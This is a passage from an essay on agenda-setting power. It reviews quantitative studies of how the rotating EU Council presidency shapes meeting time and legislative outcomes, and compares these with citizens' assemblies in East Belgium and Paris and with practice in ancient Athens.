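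Control over scheduling can affect the substance of a decision. In early 1999 Germany held the Council presidency and disliked an informal agreement, reached under the previous chair, on a law about scrapped cars. It delayed formal adoption for a few months, until the end of its term, and used the time to assemble a group of governments large enough to block the law.

### How the chair divides the Council's time

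Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, measured how much the Council's attention shifts when the chair changes. He used meeting records from 1995 to 2014 for the working parties, the groups of officials who settle most details of new laws, to calculate the share of meeting time that went to each of 17 policy areas each month. He then removed the long-term trends and divided the remaining variation into a part that followed the six-month terms, a part that followed the seasons, and a remainder.

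| Policy area | Variation that followed presidency terms |
|---|---|
| Research | 37% |
| Telecommunications | 29% |
| Development | 29% |
| Fisheries | 28% |
| Transport | 10% |
| Education, youth and culture | 6% |
| Environment | 0% |

The share of meeting time that a presidency gave to research policy typically differed from the average by about 31%. If the average were 4%, one presidency might give research about 5.2% and another about 2.8%.

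Häge calls his analysis a "hoop test", a test that can rule out a claim but can't prove it. If presidency terms had explained none of the variation in the Council's attention, he could have rejected the claim that chairs control it. But he had no direct measure of what each presidency wanted, and a crisis that happened to last for one six-month term would produce the same pattern.

The zero for the environment is probably because one working party deals with all internal environmental policy and by convention meets every week, so the chair can't easily give the area more or less time. But the chair may still be able to get more laws finished without holding more meetings. Häge's later review cites Andreas Warntjen's finding that, between 1984 and 2003, governments that cared more about the environment got a larger share of the pending environmental proposals adopted during their terms.

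### Who is in the chair at the end

In the model by Bernheim and colleagues, the last proposer has the greatest advantage when members know the order of proposers and the process has a known end. The EU Council has a known order but usually no fixed end, so it does not test their theorem directly. We can still ask whether a country does better when it chairs the Council at the final decision than when it chairs earlier.

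Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, studied this using the Decision-Making in the European Union data set. For disputed issues in laws pending in 1999 and 2000, experts had placed each government's position and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Warntjen used 94 of these issues, with up to 15 governments per issue, for a total of 1,381 observations.

He first had to estimate what each outcome would have been if the presidency made no difference. One of his two estimates assumes that governments compromise:

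predicted outcome = sum of (s × v × p) ÷ sum of (s × v),

where p is a government's position, v is its voting power and s is how much it cares about the issue. For example, three equally powerful and equally concerned governments at 0, 30 and 90 would settle on 40. If the actual outcome were 55, Warntjen would count this as a success for the government at 90. His other estimate assumes hard bargaining, in which the outcome is either no change or the position of the least eager government whose vote the others need.

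The table gives the estimated chance that an outcome was closer to a government's position than predicted.

| Type of bargaining assumed | Did the Commission support the government? | Not in the chair | In the chair at the final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

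Holding the chair at the end raised the chance of success by about 16 percentage points in three of the four cases and by 23 in the fourth. Having the Commission's support brought a similar benefit. Governments gained no consistent advantage from holding the chair when the Commission introduced the proposal, when ministers reached political agreement at the first reading, or at other times.

Two other analyses reached much the same conclusion. Schalk and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, found that the presidency added to a country's bargaining power only in the final stages. Thomson, in *The council presidency in the European Union*, found that outcomes were more favourable to the country holding the presidency when a law was adopted, though according to Warntjen this result was significant only at the 10% level. All three analyses used the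 same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had studied different laws.

They also measured success in different ways. Warntjen objects that the other two compare distances across issues that have nothing in common. In a law on education, for example, 100 on one scale meant spending €2.5 billion, while 100 on another meant using the phrase "European Education Area". He avoids this by testing only whether an outcome was closer to the chair's position than predicted, but this can't show how much closer the chair brought it.

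### Influence over the result or over its timing

A chair that cannot change a text can still appear powerful if it chooses when to finish it. Suppose no chair can alter any text, and each text is equally likely to favour or disfavour whichever country is in the chair. If every chair finishes the texts it likes and leaves the rest to its successor, every law will favour the country that held the chair when the law passed, while any other country will do well only about half the time. The data would then show a large advantage for the final chair.

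Warntjen accepts that the presidency might affect timing rather than content. Häge's review also cites Mareike Kleine's argument that chairs avoid files on which they hold unusual views, because nobody would trust them as brokers. Britain did this in 1992, when it stalled a working time directive it opposed. If chairs generally do this, studies of completed laws will miss many cases in which the chair would have lost.

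Governments may also adjust their own positions. Allerkamp (2015) points out in *The Presidency Effect* that countries holding the presidency are less likely than others to vote no or abstain, and that some change their position before or during their term. A country that moves towards the likely outcome ends up close to it without having influenced anyone.

Another problem is that Warntjen dates the final act to when the Council signed the law, but ministers had sometimes agreed on the content earlier, under a different chair. If the advantage came from making the last serious proposal, the chair at the time of the political agreement should have benefited too, but it did not. Warntjen thinks the final chair benefits mainly from private information and time pressure.

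Findings about money are harder to explain by timing alone. Häge's review cites Aksoy's finding that countries received a larger share of EU transfers when they held the presidency during budget negotiations. It also cites Carnegie and Marinov's finding that countries used their terms to direct more development aid to their former colonies. These findings fit the bargaining models, in which agenda setters have the most power when a group is dividing something. But the gains were far smaller than the half or more that those models predict for a proposer under majority rule. Häge finds it puzzling that the other governments allowed any gain, since they could easily see who benefited and overrule the chair.

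The evidence is therefore consistent with a modest advantage for whoever presides at the end, but it can't distinguish the power to shape a decision from the power to choose when to make it.

### Citizens who choose the topic

East Belgium, the German-speaking Community of Belgium, has just under 80,000 people and its own parliament. In February 2019 the parliament passed a decree setting up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies. A Citizens' Council of 24 chooses a topic, and a separate assembly of 25 to 50 people works on it.

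The Citizens' Council draws its members by lot from people who have taken part in earlier assemblies. Members serve for 18 months, and a third leave every six months, so 16 of the 24 stay at each changeover. The system had no former participants when the first council was formed, so that council combined 12 people drawn from the public, six from an earlier citizens' dialogue and one politician from each of six parties.

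Political parties in parliament, the government and any group of 100 citizens can suggest topics, but the Citizens' Council chooses. Members of the Irish assembly lacked this power because the Irish parliament set their topics. The Council's early choices included nursing care, inclusive education and affordable housing. Politicians had little reason to avoid any of these, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the Council picked a topic that parliament wanted to avoid.

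The choice of topic could also affect who chooses the next topic. If nurses are more likely than others to accept an invitation to an assembly on nursing care, they will be over-represented among the former participants from whom the Citizens' Council draws its members. A lottery can't correct this, because it is fair only to the people already in the pool. Balancing the assemblies by age, sex and education helps, but it doesn't correct for other differences between the people who accept and those who decline.

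Parliament keeps the final decision. A committee discusses the recommendations in public with members of the assembly, and the committee and the responsible minister have to give reasons for any they reject. This makes ignoring an assembly awkward but still possible, so Saintraint's warning that permanent assemblies in Belgium depend heavily on politicians' support still applies. The Citizens' Council's effect is also hard to judge, because nobody knows which topics parliament would have chosen without it.

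In 2021, Paris created a permanent assembly of 100 members, drawn by lot, who can choose a topic and also work on it themselves. The assembly drafted a bill on homelessness, which the city council adopted in July 2024. This arrangement lets members follow a problem through to a detailed proposal, but it offers less protection against people who choose a topic with an answer already in mind. In East Belgium, such people would have to hand the topic to a new group, much as the presiding section in Athens had to hand its programme to nine presiders from other tribes.

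### Staff and rules that do not rotate

Each of these systems changes the people in charge of the agenda but keeps some of the staff who help them. In East Belgium, a permanent secretary from parliament's administration organizes the Citizens' Council and the assemblies. The secretary doesn't choose the topics, but Council members, who serve for 18 months, probably rely on the secretary to explain how the system works and what has been tried before. Athens had a public clerk who kept the lists of money owed to the state and brought out the right one when a payment was due.

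The EU Council's General Secretariat has a larger role. Before each term, working party chairs ask for more rooms and interpreters than the Council has. One official from the presiding country works closely with a unit of the Secretariat to decide which requests come first. Secretariat staff also chair some working parties on administrative matters.

Häge's method could not detect a steady influence of this kind. If the Secretariat favoured the same policy areas under every presidency, its effect would be part of the average or the long-term trend, and he removed the trend before looking for differences between terms. The weekly environment meetings show how strong such a routine can be. The chair changed forty times in twenty years with no measurable effect on the environment's share of meeting time.

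Governments have sometimes wanted more continuity than rotation allows. Since 2009, under the Treaty of Lisbon, the European Council, where heads of government meet, has had an elected president with a term of two and a half years, renewable once. A permanent official chairs the meetings of foreign ministers. Häge explains that both bodies deal with long-term questions, for which a new chair every six months is a particular disadvantage. A longer process strengthens this argument for permanent officials, but it also gives them more chances to shape the agenda.

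Rotation also doesn't settle who writes the rules or who can change them. Athenian law restricted the lottery for the Council to citizens, whose parents both had to be citizens. The EU's treaties reserve the presidency for governments. East Belgium's parliament wrote the decree that gives the Citizens' Council its powers, and could repeal that decree. In Athens, the Assembly could suspend the rules, and it voted to do so in 411 BC.
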